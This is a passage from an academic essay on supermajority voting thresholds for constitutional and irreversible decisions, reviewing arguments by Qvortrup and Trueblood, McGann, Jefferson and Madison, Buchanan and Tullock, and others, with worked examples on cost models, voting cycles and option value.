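Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, start from equality, as Schwartzberg does, but reach the opposite conclusion for binding referendums on constitutional questions. Following the philosopher Charles Beitz, they hold that political equality concerns people's standing in a community as well as the weight of their votes. A vote on ordinary policy leaves everyone's standing intact, and voters can reverse it at the next election. But a constitutional referendum may decide who can take part in politics and on what terms, and the losers have no scheduled chance to reverse it.

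Qvortrup and Trueblood imagine a country in which 51% of the people speak one language and 49% another. A new constitution that abolishes the rights of the smaller language group passes by 51% to 49%. Every ballot counts equally, but the smaller group had little chance of defeating the proposal, and the result takes away part of its standing. Qvortrup and Trueblood conclude that a referendum needs broader agreement when its result will be hard to reverse. They even think it contradictory to treat a referendum as irreversible while denying that it needs a special majority.

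Their example supports a veto for each language group better than it supports a percentage threshold. A 60% threshold would protect the 49% in their example but not a language group of 20%, whereas requiring a majority within each group would protect both. Their own proposals partly reflect this. They recommend a minimum turnout for all such referendums and, in deeply divided societies, a majority within each community. A turnout rule alone is a weak safeguard, because if half the electorate must vote and a simple majority of them decides, just over a quarter of the electorate can change the constitution.

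Requiring more than one majority need not paralyse a country. Switzerland requires some referendums to win a majority of cantons as well as of voters. Qvortrup and Trueblood report that 228 of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015 failed, but only nine failed because of this rule.

Like Goodin and List, Schwartzberg complains that arguments for supermajority rules don't establish a specific number. Qvortrup and Trueblood answer that the right requirement depends on the country and the question, and should be judged by whether it secures equal standing. This is reasonable, since a standard can be sound without requiring the same threshold everywhere. But people who disagree about the commitment will also disagree about whose standing it threatens, and somebody has to choose the threshold before the vote. If a simple majority chooses it, the threshold protects a minority only as far as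 the majority allows.

### What deserves protection

It seems to matter whether an entrenched rule protects free speech or farm subsidies, but the arguments so far treat all entrenched rules alike. Levitsky and Ziblatt divide restraints on majorities into those that democracy needs and those that subvert it. They would put individual liberties and the democratic process itself beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, but they think that whoever wins the most votes should govern and that a majority of legislators should be able to pass ordinary laws. This standard justifies a two-thirds requirement for changing basic democratic rights, but not the Senate filibuster.

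Argentina shows why the democratic process belongs in the protected group. Juan Perón won a fair presidential election in 1946, and his party took 109 of the 158 seats in Congress. It then impeached three of the five Supreme Court judges and made it a crime to show disrespect to the government. Entrenched rules against such conduct limit the present majority so that a different majority can form later and make its own decisions. A two-thirds threshold may not be enough to protect those rules, since Perón's party held 69% of the seats and could have met that threshold in that chamber.

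Hohnerlein offers a different reason for looking at content, which is that a constitution should supply standards for justifying laws to everyone they bind, including people who voted against them. He would accept an unamendable clause that protected the basic idea of free and equal people governing themselves, but not one that protected a particular way of carrying out that idea, such as a federal structure. He would leave even the details of the electoral system to ordinary majorities, as long as courts kept elections fair. Constitutions can reflect such differences by having several amendment procedures, which Dixon and Landau recommend in *Tiered Constitutional Design* as a way to combine rigidity with flexibility.

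A test of content can rule out slavery even when enough people vote for it to meet a supermajority threshold. But the test doesn't remove the need for a procedure, because people disagree about what counts as a basic right. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the list of basic rights will always be disputed and will change over time. They now include the freedom to marry someone of the same sex, which hardly any drafter in 1900 would have included. A permanent list written that year might have protected some liberties well but permanently excluded others.

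### Today's losers and tomorrow's winners

The political scientist Anthony McGann, whose work Vermeule discusses in The New Republic, argues that simple majority rule protects minorities better than any higher threshold, because it makes bad outcomes easiest to overturn. He rejects the idea that a society must trade equality against minority protection.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would try to make the worst result as good as possible. If they were choosing a voting rule, they wouldn't know which group they would belong to or what the status quo would be. For McGann, the worst result is to be stuck with a bad outcome because too few others would also prefer some alternative. Raising the threshold makes some alliances too small to win and makes no new ones large enough, so the worst case can get worse but can't improve. Thresholds of half or less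 don't help, because two contradictory proposals could both pass. Simple majority rule is therefore the safest choice.

In one of McGann's examples, eight voters form three blocs of three, three and two. Simple majority rule requires five votes, so any two blocs can win together and the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. If the threshold rises to six, only the two larger blocs can win together, so a rule meant to protect minorities leaves the smallest bloc with no influence. At seven, every bloc has a veto. The smallest can then block new harms, but it can't end an existing one without the support of both other blocs.

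Majority coalitions are also unstable, and McGann thinks this is good for minorities. If two blocs share all the benefits, the excluded bloc can offer one of them a better deal and take the other's place. This gives the winners a reason not to treat the losers too badly. A minority can also trade its votes on matters it cares little about for votes on those it considers vital. McGann points to stable countries such as the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, where parliaments represent many parties and decide by simple majority, and governing coalitions change.

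The argument depends on some members of the majority being willing to bargain with the minority. In Northern Ireland, unionists held a majority in every parliament from 1921 to 1972. The division between unionists and nationalists dominated politics, so the nationalist minority had little prospect of splitting the unionists. Nationalists were free to look for allies under simple majority rule, but they did not enter government in those fifty years.

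McGann's argument also depends on decisions being reversible, because joining a winning coalition later protects people only if that coalition can undo what the earlier one did. The table below shows how many allies a group of 20 needs, in a population of 100 where everyone votes, to repeal a rule it dislikes and how many it needs to prevent one.

| Votes needed to pass or repeal | Allies needed to repeal | Allies needed to block |
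|---|---|---|
| 51 | 31 | 30 |
| 67 | 47 | 14 |
| 75 | 55 | 6 |
| 90 | 70 | 0 |

For ordinary laws, a minority might reasonably care most about being able to repeal them, as McGann does, and so prefer simple majority rule. When a rule is permanent, no majority can repeal it, and the minority can protect itself only by blocking the rule before it passes. The same reasoning then favours a higher threshold for adoption. This holds as long as the minority can tolerate the status quo or improve it by ordinary law, but not if a permanent commitment is its only escape from a worse condition.

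McGann also argues that a law's effects depend on technology, customs and judges as well as on its text, and this argument is stronger when a commitment is permanent. A right to own weapons, for example, means something different as weapons become more destructive. People who vote to protect today's outcome may therefore protect only today's wording, which may later have effects that none of them wanted.

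### Nuclear power and the limits of majority rule

West Germans debated this condition in the 1980s, when protesters opposed nuclear power stations that elected governments had approved. The political scientist Bernd Guggenberger and the sociologist Claus Offe argued that majority rule presupposes that decisions can be undone, because the losers' reason to accept defeat is that they may win next time. Nuclear power seemed to remove that reason, since the waste would remain dangerous long after everyone then voting had died.

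Even a law that is easy to repeal can have effects that repeal will not remove. German politicians later changed their minds about nuclear power, and the country's last reactors closed in April 2023. But the waste remains, and the plutonium in it takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

If any irreversible effect were enough to rule out a majority decision, majorities could decide almost nothing. Wars and dams have permanent effects, and so does burning coal instead of using nuclear power. Irreversibility has to be a matter of degree, counting most against majority decisions where the effects are severe and nobody can compensate for them later.

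It is also unclear whether a higher threshold would satisfy the condition. If 51% of voters impose something irreversible, the other 49% have no prospect of winning on it later. Requiring 67% shrinks the losing minority to 33%, which matters, but those voters still have no such prospect. Taken strictly, Guggenberger and Offe's argument supports avoiding irreversible decisions, or making them only with everyone's consent. It doesn't show that a two-thirds majority may make irreversible decisions that a simple majority may not.

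### People who are not yet born

Even unanimous consent would leave out people who don't yet exist. Jefferson raised this problem in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, claiming that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without owning it, so each generation may use what it inherits but can't encumber it for those who follow. Jefferson concluded that no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law.

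Jefferson also argued that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years unless people renewed it. He reasoned that since the majority binds a society, its decisions lose their authority once most of the adults alive when they were made have died. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that this would take 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. The period would be longer today because people live longer.

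Jefferson's figures show how a high repeal threshold binds later generations. Suppose that a rule passes with 67% of the vote, that repeal takes two thirds, and that supporters and opponents die at the same rate without changing their minds. When half the original voters have died, the surviving supporters make up 33.5% of adults. Even if every new adult opposes the rule, opponents make up only 66.5%, just short of two thirds, and the rule stands. If repeal took only a simple majority, opponents could have won once just over a quarter of the original voters had died.

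Jefferson anticipated the objection that the power to repeal a law leaves later generations as free as an expiry date would. He answered that this would be true only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But representation is unequal, he argued, and factions take control of assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so people can get rid of a law that lapses by itself more easily than one they must repeal. These obstacles exist even under simple majority rule, and a two-thirds requirement adds another.

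In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison feared that a constitution which expired every 19 years would never gain the respect that age brings, and that each expiry would encourage factions and risk leaving the country without a government. If property laws lapsed too, people would fight over who owned what, and few would invest as the expiry date approached. He also argued that the living owe something to the dead, because they inherit the earth with its improvements, and because some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as repelling an invasion.

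Madison's deepest objection to Jefferson concerned consent. He argued that majority rule rests on an agreement, not a law of nature. That agreement could equally have required a larger share than a majority, and in strict theory everyone must assent to it. People born later never expressly assented. If silence can't count as assent, every new adult would have to approve the whole system, and even Jefferson's majorities would bind nobody who hadn't approved it. Madison therefore thought that people tacitly accept established laws as long as they don't positively object.

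Madison's argument that silence implies acceptance is a strong reply to automatic expiry, but it gives little support to permanent commitments. Silence is a sign of acceptance only when objecting could make a difference, and nobody can change a permanent rule by objecting to it. High repeal thresholds raise a similar problem. If 60% of voters ask to repeal a rule and it remains in force because repeal takes two thirds, most voters have objected, and Madison's argument no longer explains why the rule binds them.

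Raising the adoption threshold doesn't solve the problem of consent either, because even a unanimous vote excludes people not yet born. A higher threshold might help future people indirectly, because it gives more power to any group of living voters who care about them. But those voters would be guessing what their descendants will want, and the descendants could not correct a wrong guess.

Madison suggested that the burdens one generation imposes on the next should not exceed the benefits that come with them. A permanent ban on something catastrophic might easily meet that standard, but applying it to most other commitments would require the living to estimate burdens and benefits centuries ahead. Later generations can check the estimate behind a public debt and renegotiate or default if it was badly wrong, but they have no such remedy for a permanent commitment.

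## Models of cost and stability that yield a threshold

Economists and political scientists have built models that specify how many votes to require, which Madison's comparison of burdens with benefits does not. Some models identify the threshold at which collective decisions burden people least, and others identify the threshold above which a decision, once made, will not be overturned at the next vote. The resulting thresholds range from a bare majority to near unanimity, mostly because the models make different assumptions.

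### The costs of losing and of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what decisions would come up. Such a person faces external costs, which are the losses they expect when others make decisions against their interests, and decision costs, which are the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

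External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street and charge them to all taxpayers, the town would spend far too much on streets. External costs fall as the threshold rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a loss they haven't agreed to. Decision costs rise with the threshold. When a proposal needs only half the votes, its sponsors can replace a supporter who asks for too much. Near unanimity they can't replace anyone, so each voter has a reason to hold out for most of the gain. Economists have since studied this problem in bargaining experiments. Buchanan and Tullock thought decision costs might approach infinity in a large group, if they include the loss from worthwhile agreements that people never reach.

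The best threshold minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose external costs are 100(1 − *q*)² and decision costs are 50*q*².

| Threshold | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 67% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With these invented figures, the best threshold is two thirds. If decisions could do twice as much harm, it would be 80%. Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers, so their model can turn estimates of cost into a threshold but doesn't supply the estimates.

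They expected the threshold a person would choose to vary with the subject. For decisions that could take away someone's property or basic rights, a person would want near unanimity, as when a city asks nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree before it changes the permitted use of a plot. For schools, fire safety or mosquito control, a person would accept a lower threshold. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treat decision costs as the only economic reason for accepting less than unanimity.

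In this model simple majority rule has no special status. Buchanan and Tullock saw little difference between 51% and 49%, unless someone could show that one of the cost curves bends sharply at the midpoint. There is reason to think one does. Barbera and Jackson (2000) point out in *Choosing How to Choose* that if the threshold is half or less and the group is evenly split, each half can keep reversing what the other has just done. They add that this doesn't happen when a decision can't be reversed, as when a university gives a professor tenure. A permanent commitment can't be reversed either, so the danger of endless reversals is no reason to stop 40% of voters from adopting one. The case against letting them do so has to rest on the harm to everyone else.

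The model also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society divided into fixed classes or ethnic groups, one of which can expect to keep winning. They also assume that everyone agrees on the voting rule, because otherwise the group would need a rule for choosing the rule, and so on without end. These assumptions are more plausible if people settle the threshold for permanent commitments long before anyone proposes a particular commitment. Once a proposal exists, most voters know whether they want it to pass and will judge any threshold accordingly.

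A permanent commitment also imposes costs on future generations. If no threshold, not even unanimity, reduces those costs, they add the same amount to the total at every threshold. The best threshold stays the same, but even it may now be worse than making no commitment. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar comparison for ordinary decisions and conclude that people should leave a matter to private choice if collective decisions would cost them more under every available rule.

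### Cost curves with no single lowest point

The table above has a single lowest total because of the shapes of its two cost curves. Nguyen (2024) argues in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that other shapes are just as possible. Buchanan and Tullock themselves drew external costs for property rights as staying high until near unanimity and then dropping steeply. Decision costs may also level off as support grows, because hesitant voters find it easier to join a large group than a small one.

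With curves like these, the lowest total can be at an extreme. If external costs are 100(1 − *q*²) and decision costs are 60*q*, the total is 105 at a threshold of 50%, 96 at two thirds and 60 at unanimity, which is the lowest. If decision costs double to 120*q*, the total at unanimity is 120, and the lowest total is 100, which people reach by leaving the matter to private choice.

The curve can also be flat. If winning over each additional voter costs exactly as much as the proposal would cost that voter, raising the threshold increases decision costs by the same amount that it reduces external costs, so every threshold is equally good. Nguyen doesn't claim that such an exact balance is realistic. But even a nearly flat curve would make the choice between 60% and 75% close to arbitrary, and people would need a reason other than cost to prefer one.

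Nguyen's real-world example of an extreme solution, the near-unanimous voting of Communist parties, is less persuasive. Members risked their careers if they opposed the leadership. Unanimity may have been useful to a party, but votes cast under such pressure are weak evidence of a proposal's costs to the people who vote for it. The same would be true of a 95% vote for a permanent commitment in a country where opposing it was dangerous.

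### The case for a simple majority

Buchanan and Tullock left open whether anything makes 50% special. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed an answer by imagining a person who wants to minimise how often the group decides against them, whether by passing what they oppose or by rejecting what they support. Rae thought simple majority rule would be this person's best choice if they had no idea which proposals would come up and were as likely to favour one as to oppose it. Michael Taylor proved this the same year.

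Suppose there are five voters, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. If a proposal needs three votes to pass, a given voter gets their way 69% of the time. If it needs four, they get their way 63% of the time, and if it needs all five, 53%. A higher threshold raises the voter's chance of stopping a proposal they oppose, but it lowers their chance of passing one they support by a larger amount.

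Barbera and Jackson give a short proof that doesn't require even odds. A vote satisfies the most people when the larger group wins. The larger group always wins under majority rule, so majority rule gives the highest total of satisfied voters over a series of votes. Under any supermajority rule, the smaller group sometimes wins, so the total is lower. When all voters are in the same position, the rule with the highest total is also best for each of them.

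The proof assumes that every disappointed voter loses the same amount, whether they have to live under a new rule they oppose or go without one they want. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the decisions ahead, but poor for cases like Law and McGowan's imagined vote on slavery.

### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Dropping that assumption gives a simple formula. Suppose a proposal brings each supporter a gain of *G* and each opponent a loss of *L*. If a share *y* of the voters supports it, the average gain is *yG* and the average loss is (1 − *y*)*L*. The proposal does more good than harm when *yG* is greater than (1 − *y*)*L*, or equivalently when *y* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G*).

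| Stakes | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Losers lose half as much as winners gain | 33% |
| Losers lose as much as winners gain | 50% |
| Losers lose twice as much | 67% |
| Losers lose nine times as much | 90% |

A group that adopts a two-thirds rule is in effect assuming that opponents typically have twice as much to lose as supporters have to gain. People who disagree about thresholds can then at least argue about whether that ratio is right. Tying the threshold to this ratio also partly answers the complaint by Schwartzberg and by Goodin and List that arguments for supermajority rules never lead to a specific number.

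Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, proved that the formula also works when the stakes vary across people and proposals. In his model, each proposal's effect on each voter is random, everyone votes for whatever benefits them, and *L* and *G* are the average loss and the average gain. The best threshold does not depend on the number of voters.

Malyshev also shows how simple majority rule can make everyone poorer. Suppose 21 people vote on a series of proposals, each of which gives every supporter a gain of 1 and every opponent a loss of 2. A proposal with 11 supporters passes, and the group loses 9 overall. If different people lose each time, everyone ends up worse off. Under a threshold of more than two thirds, a proposal needs 15 votes, and the group gains at least 3 whenever one passes. Malyshev uses the term "pit of losses" for the range of conditions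 in which majority decisions do harm on average. These conditions arise when proposals are moderately bad on average. When proposals are much worse, few get a majority, so the threshold makes little difference.

Applying the formula requires comparing one person's loss with another's gain, which is hard even when both people are alive and can be asked. The formula also uses averages, so a fixed two-thirds threshold will be too high for some proposals and too low for others. A group that knew the stakes of each proposal could do better by weighing them directly. A threshold is useful when people know roughly what kind of decision is coming but not the details.

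Making a rule permanent does not necessarily raise the best threshold. If each loser loses as much every year as each winner gains, permanence increases both amounts in the same proportion, and the threshold stays at 50%. Permanence raises the threshold only if it adds more to the losses than to the gains. This could happen if the rule becomes less suitable as circumstances change, or if the losers would otherwise have found a way to reduce the harm. If the status quo is terrible for the rule's supporters, *G* is large and the best threshold may be below 50%.

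People born later matter even more to the result. Suppose everyone affected by a commitment gains or loses the same amount, so that it is worthwhile if it benefits more than half of them. Suppose also that today's voters are a tenth of those affected. If the commitment benefits only 40% of later people, then even if it also benefits every current voter, only 46% of those affected gain, and it does more harm than good. If it benefits 60% of later people, those beneficiaries alone are 54% of everyone affected, and the commitment is worthwhile even if every current voter opposes it. When later people far outnumber the living, the size of today's majority matters mainly as evidence about how later people will fare.

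### Voting cycles and the number of options

The models so far compare one proposal with the status quo. When there are three or more options, a higher threshold has a different use, preventing majority preferences from going in circles. Suppose three equally large groups must choose among rules A, B and C. From best to worst, the first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever rule is in force, two thirds would like to replace it.

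A threshold above two thirds makes such a cycle impossible with three options. If more than two thirds of voters support each of the three steps, fewer than a third oppose any one step. Even if no voter opposes more than one step, the opponents together make up less than the whole electorate. At least one voter must therefore support all three steps, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which nobody with a consistent ranking can do. With *m* options there are at most *m* steps, so by the same reasoning support must exceed (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is 75% for four options and 90% for ten. Goodin and List's rule for inferring laws from votes on several propositions uses the same arithmetic.

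Many political choices, such as a tax rate or the size of an army, have a continuous range of options. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, review earlier work showing that if a choice has *d* continuous dimensions, the threshold must exceed *d*/(*d* + 1). One dimension requires a simple majority, two require more than two thirds, and nine require more than 90%. The threshold approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows.

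Cycles cause a further problem when the result is permanent. In an ordinary cycle the law keeps changing, which is a nuisance, but every group has a chance to win again. If the rule that wins the final vote becomes permanent, the cycle stops there, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. In the example above, an organiser who wants A can hold a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then a final vote between A and B, which A wins. An organiser who wants C can start with A against B and finish with C against A. Either way, two thirds of the voters would have preferred some other rule to the permanent one. A threshold above two thirds would have blocked all of these changes and left the existing rule in force, whatever it was.

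Pongou and Tondji argue that legislatures need lower thresholds than these if members can propose amendments. A group that wants to replace the existing policy may then decide against it, because opponents could respond with a proposal that would win and leave some of the group worse off than under the existing policy. Under this procedure, simple majority rule is enough to guarantee a stable policy among up to four options, and ten options require more than 80% instead of more than 90%. If no voter is indifferent between any two options, simple majority rule is enough for any number of options.

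They apply their results to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. As a choice between two options, it needed only a simple majority. But the decision also affected immigration, trade, national security and living standards, and if those count as four continuous dimensions, the appropriate threshold is 80%. The threshold therefore depends on how the analyst describes the vote. By their own theorem, it also drops from 80% to a simple majority once voters have a strict preference between any two options. These results are a weak basis for claiming that the 52% vote to leave was not enough. The example does show that a yes-or-no question can conceal a choice among many options, as voters found when they learned that there were several ways to leave.

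### How 64% can be enough

The threshold *d*/(*d* + 1) allows for every possible pattern of opinion, including very unlikely ones. If opinion is less divided, a much lower threshold will do. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) gave conditions under which a threshold of 64% guarantees that at least one option is unbeatable, however many dimensions there are. That option is the mean voter's favourite, which is the average of all the voters' favourite positions. Their paper extended a 1988 result that had narrower conditions.

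In the 1988 version, each voter has a favourite position and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. The distribution of favourite positions must be concave. Roughly, this means that the number of voters at any position halfway between two others is at least the average of the numbers at those two. Voters can become fewer towards the edges, but they can't split into separate camps with few people in between.

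A two-dimensional example shows where the figure comes from. Suppose voters' favourite positions are spread evenly over a triangle, and the status quo is at the triangle's centre of mass, which is the mean voter's position. A rival option right beside it attracts everyone on its side of a line between the two. The worst line for the status quo runs parallel to one side of the triangle. It leaves the status quo with a smaller triangle whose sides are two thirds as long, so its area is (2/3)², or four ninths, of the original. The rival gets the other five ninths of voters, or 55.6%. No rival can do better, so any threshold above 55.6% protects the status quo.

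With *d* dimensions, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*. The table compares this with the threshold that allows for every pattern of opinion.

| Dimensions | Any pattern of opinion | Caplin and Nalebuff's 1988 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 63.2% |

As *d* grows, (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d* approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.368, so the threshold approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or just over 63.2%, which rounds up to 64%.

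This is probably the best mathematical argument for a threshold near the familiar two thirds, because it doesn't depend on estimates of anyone's gains and losses. But it fails when society is polarised. If the voters form three equal camps at the corners of the triangle, for any position another is closer to two of the camps, so two thirds of the voters will support moving to it. A permanent commitment is most controversial when opinion is divided into camps like these.

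The result also guarantees only that some option would survive later challenges. It doesn't show that this option is good, or that a proposal which wins 64% of the vote is the unbeatable one. A permanent commitment faces no later challenges, so it doesn't need a threshold to make it stable. A 64% threshold can still limit the power of whoever sets the order of votes, but only where opinion has a common centre.

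### Rules that would survive a vote on themselves

People can vote on thresholds as well as on laws. In California, school bonds used to need two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the threshold to 55%. Barbera and Jackson use this case to introduce their concept of a self-stable rule, which is a rule that people would not vote to replace when voting under that same rule.

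In their model, each voter knows how likely they are to favour change in future votes but doesn't know what the proposals will be. Each prefers the threshold that gives them the best chance of getting their way. If all voters are equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority rule, and it is the only self-stable rule apart from a tie-breaking variant. This is true even if each voter is 99% likely to prefer the status quo, because each can expect to be on the larger side whichever way a vote goes.

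The result changes when voters differ. Suppose that in a group of ten, six reformers are each 99% likely to favour any change and four conservatives are each 1% likely to. The reformers' favourite threshold is four votes and the conservatives' is eight. If the group begins with simple majority rule, which takes six votes, the reformers can lower the threshold to four. But four votes are then enough to change the threshold again, so the conservatives can raise it to eight. The six reformers are a majority and would prefer a lower threshold, but they now need eight votes to change it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

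Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters, in which three favour a threshold of two votes, one favours three and one favours four. If the threshold is two, the last two voters can raise it to three. If it is three, the other three can lower it back to two.

Constitutions often avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for changing the voting rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority rule for ordinary laws is always stable if changing it takes unanimity, because at least one voter would always oppose raising the threshold and at least one would always oppose lowering it. The more common combination, a simple majority for laws and two thirds for changing the rules, is stable only if neither side is too large. In a group of 16 with 11 reformers, the reformers have just over two thirds of the votes and could lower the threshold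 for ordinary laws.

Self-stability explains which rules last, and Barbera and Jackson say they aren't trying to show which rules are better. The ten-person example is a good reason to keep those questions separate. A permanent commitment automatically passes their test because no vote could remove it, so passing is no reason to favour it. The model is also less informative about very large electorates. If millions of people decide independently, the share who will favour change is almost certain in advance, and the uncertainty that makes people care about the exact threshold largely disappears.

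### Voters who expect to grow old

Messner and Polborn's *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004) gives a different reason why voters might want a high threshold. It considers reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older people are more likely than young people to oppose such reforms, because they have less time to enjoy the benefits and may pay more of the tax because they are wealthier. Today's voters know they will be older when future reforms come up, so they choose a supermajority rule for those votes.

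Suppose that voters' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, that everyone dies at 80, and that each reform has an immediate cost to every voter and then gives each a benefit of 1 a year for life. A reform that costs 20 is a net gain for anyone with more than 20 years left. Under simple majority rule, any reform that costs less than 30 passes, because everyone under 50 gains from it.

Now suppose that people vote on the threshold for all future reforms. When those reforms come up, a voter who is 50 today will have between 30 and zero years left to live, or 15 on average. Over the rest of their life, they therefore do best if only reforms costing less than 15 pass. Everyone under 65 supports those reforms, and people under 65 are three quarters of the voters, so the 50-year-old's ideal threshold is 75%. Everyone older wants a higher threshold, so 75% defeats any lower one in a simple majority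 vote.

In this example the high threshold is bad for the electorate as a whole. Voters have 30 years left on average, so reforms that cost between 15 and 30 would bring more benefits than costs, but the 75% rule blocks them. People who haven't been born yet would also gain from many reforms and have no vote on the threshold. So a majority can choose a supermajority rule that leaves society worse off, even when each voter judges their own interests correctly. Voters' approval of high thresholds for constitutional change in many countries is therefore weak evidence that those thresholds are good. In a later model, from 2012, Messner and Polborn let voters wait before making an irreversible choice.

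### How entrenchment shrinks the changes that pass

Most of these models take a proposal as fixed and evaluate whether it should pass. In practice, its sponsors can rewrite it to win more votes, so the threshold also affects its content. In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), the legal scholar Gilbert argued that entrenchment makes law harder to change and makes the changes that do pass smaller.

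In his example, a tax rate is 1% and three legislators would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. Under simple majority rule the rate can jump to 10%, because two of the three prefer that to 1%. Under unanimity, the legislator who wants 2% must also agree and will accept only a rate closer to 2% than 1% is, so the new rate must be below 3%. The higher the threshold, the more a proposal depends on people who are almost content with the status quo.

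If opinion keeps moving in one direction, entrenched law can be both unstable and unpopular. Suppose the legislators raise the rate to 2.5% and then come to prefer 3%, 11% and 21%. They can raise it again, but only to just under 3.5%. The rate keeps changing, yet it never gets close to what most of them want. Gilbert thinks something like this happened in Texas, where four constitutional amendments between 2007 and 2015 extended a property tax exemption step by step, from totally disabled veterans to various surviving spouses and some partially disabled veterans.

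The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Before the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars racial discrimination in voting, the US Senate passed a broader draft that also protected the right to hold office, but the version that was ratified left that protection out. Gilbert and a co-author also found 37 cases in which American voters faced two conflicting proposals on the same ballot. In 24 of them, the proposal closer to the status quo got more votes. If both proposals had been equally likely to get more votes, there would be about a one in twenty chance of the milder one leading in 24 or more cases. The comparison shows that milder proposals tend to be more popular, but it doesn't show directly that raising a threshold makes laws milder, since nobody can observe what would have passed under a different rule.

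Matthew Stephenson, another legal scholar, has argued nearly the opposite about the separation of powers. He argues that when laws are hard to repeal, a party that briefly controls every branch of government has more reason to pass an extreme one, because its opponents will struggle to remove it. Gilbert replies that his own theory applies when opinion shifts gradually and some of the needed votes belong to moderates, while Stephenson's applies when one side suddenly has all the votes it needs. Both situations can arise with a permanent commitment. A high adoption threshold would usually force supporters to moderate their proposal. But if a crisis gave them enough votes anyway, they would be strongly tempted to ask for everything at once, because nobody could ever repeal the result.

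Moderation has a drawback too when the result is final, because a commitment that becomes unchangeable at the first vote stays wherever the first compromise left it. A tax rate, by contrast, can still reach 10% in small steps. Gilbert also points out that deeper entrenchment gives more power to whoever drafts the original text, because a wider range of provisions will survive once they are in place. His example is Iraq's 2005 constitution, which is hard to amend and governs a population whose views differ widely, so it mattered a great deal who sat on the drafting body. If no later vote can change a text, any provision will survive, and the drafters' choice among the versions that could win the first vote is final.

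## Models of votes that cannot be undone

When a proposal can't be undone once it passes, people have a reason to delay the vote until they know more. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value. Economists first studied it in single investors, such as a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see next year's prices. They later asked whether voters use the chance to wait as well as a single investor does. Voters often don't, and in several models a higher threshold helps.

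### Option value in a single decision

Suppose a permanent commitment will be worth either +1 or −0.6, with equal chance, compared with 0 for the status quo. Next year the group deciding will learn which. Committing now is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2 on average, so a group that had to decide now or never should commit. If the group can wait, it can commit after good news and keep the status quo after bad news. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5 on average, and the difference of 0.3 is the option value.

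This advantage exists only because the commitment is permanent. If the group could repeal the rule next year without loss, it could adopt it now, drop it after bad news, and do at least as well as by waiting.

The figure of 0.5 also depends on next year's voters deciding well. If they would adopt a good commitment only 70% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, the same as committing now. The value of waiting for a group therefore depends on how it will vote later, which depends partly on the threshold.

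### Voters who are still learning what they want

Messner and Polborn (2012) model this problem in two periods in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*. One of their examples is a country deciding whether to join the euro. Its voters don't yet know how much they would gain from joining, and they may be unable to go back if they do.

In the simplest version, there are two periods, and each voter has an even chance of benefiting from the project in each. The project costs every voter *c* per period, where *c* is between 0 and 1, and gives 1 to each voter who benefits. At the first vote, voters know whether they would benefit in the first period but not in the second. If the project passes, it stays in place for both periods. If it fails, voters learn whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again under the same threshold.

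Without a second vote, a voter who benefits now expects 1 in this period and 0.5 in the next, minus costs of 2*c*, and so supports the project if *c* is below 0.75. A voter who doesn't benefit now expects only 0.5 − 2*c* and supports the project if *c* is below 0.25. Everyone therefore supports projects with *c* below 0.25 and opposes those with *c* above 0.75. If all costs are equally likely, supporters of a disputed project gain on average as much as its opponents lose, and simple majority rule is best.

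A second vote changes how people vote the first time. In a large electorate, a project benefits about half the voters in any period, so one that fails now has about an even chance of passing later under simple majority rule and almost no chance under a two-thirds rule. If it passes later, it will give the average voter about 0.5 − *c*. The table shows what two voters can expect in total from each choice.

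| Voter at the first vote | Adopting now | Waiting under simple majority | Waiting under two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't benefit now from a cheap project (*c* = 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0 |
| Benefits now from an expensive project (*c* = 0.8) | −0.10 | −0.15 | about 0 |

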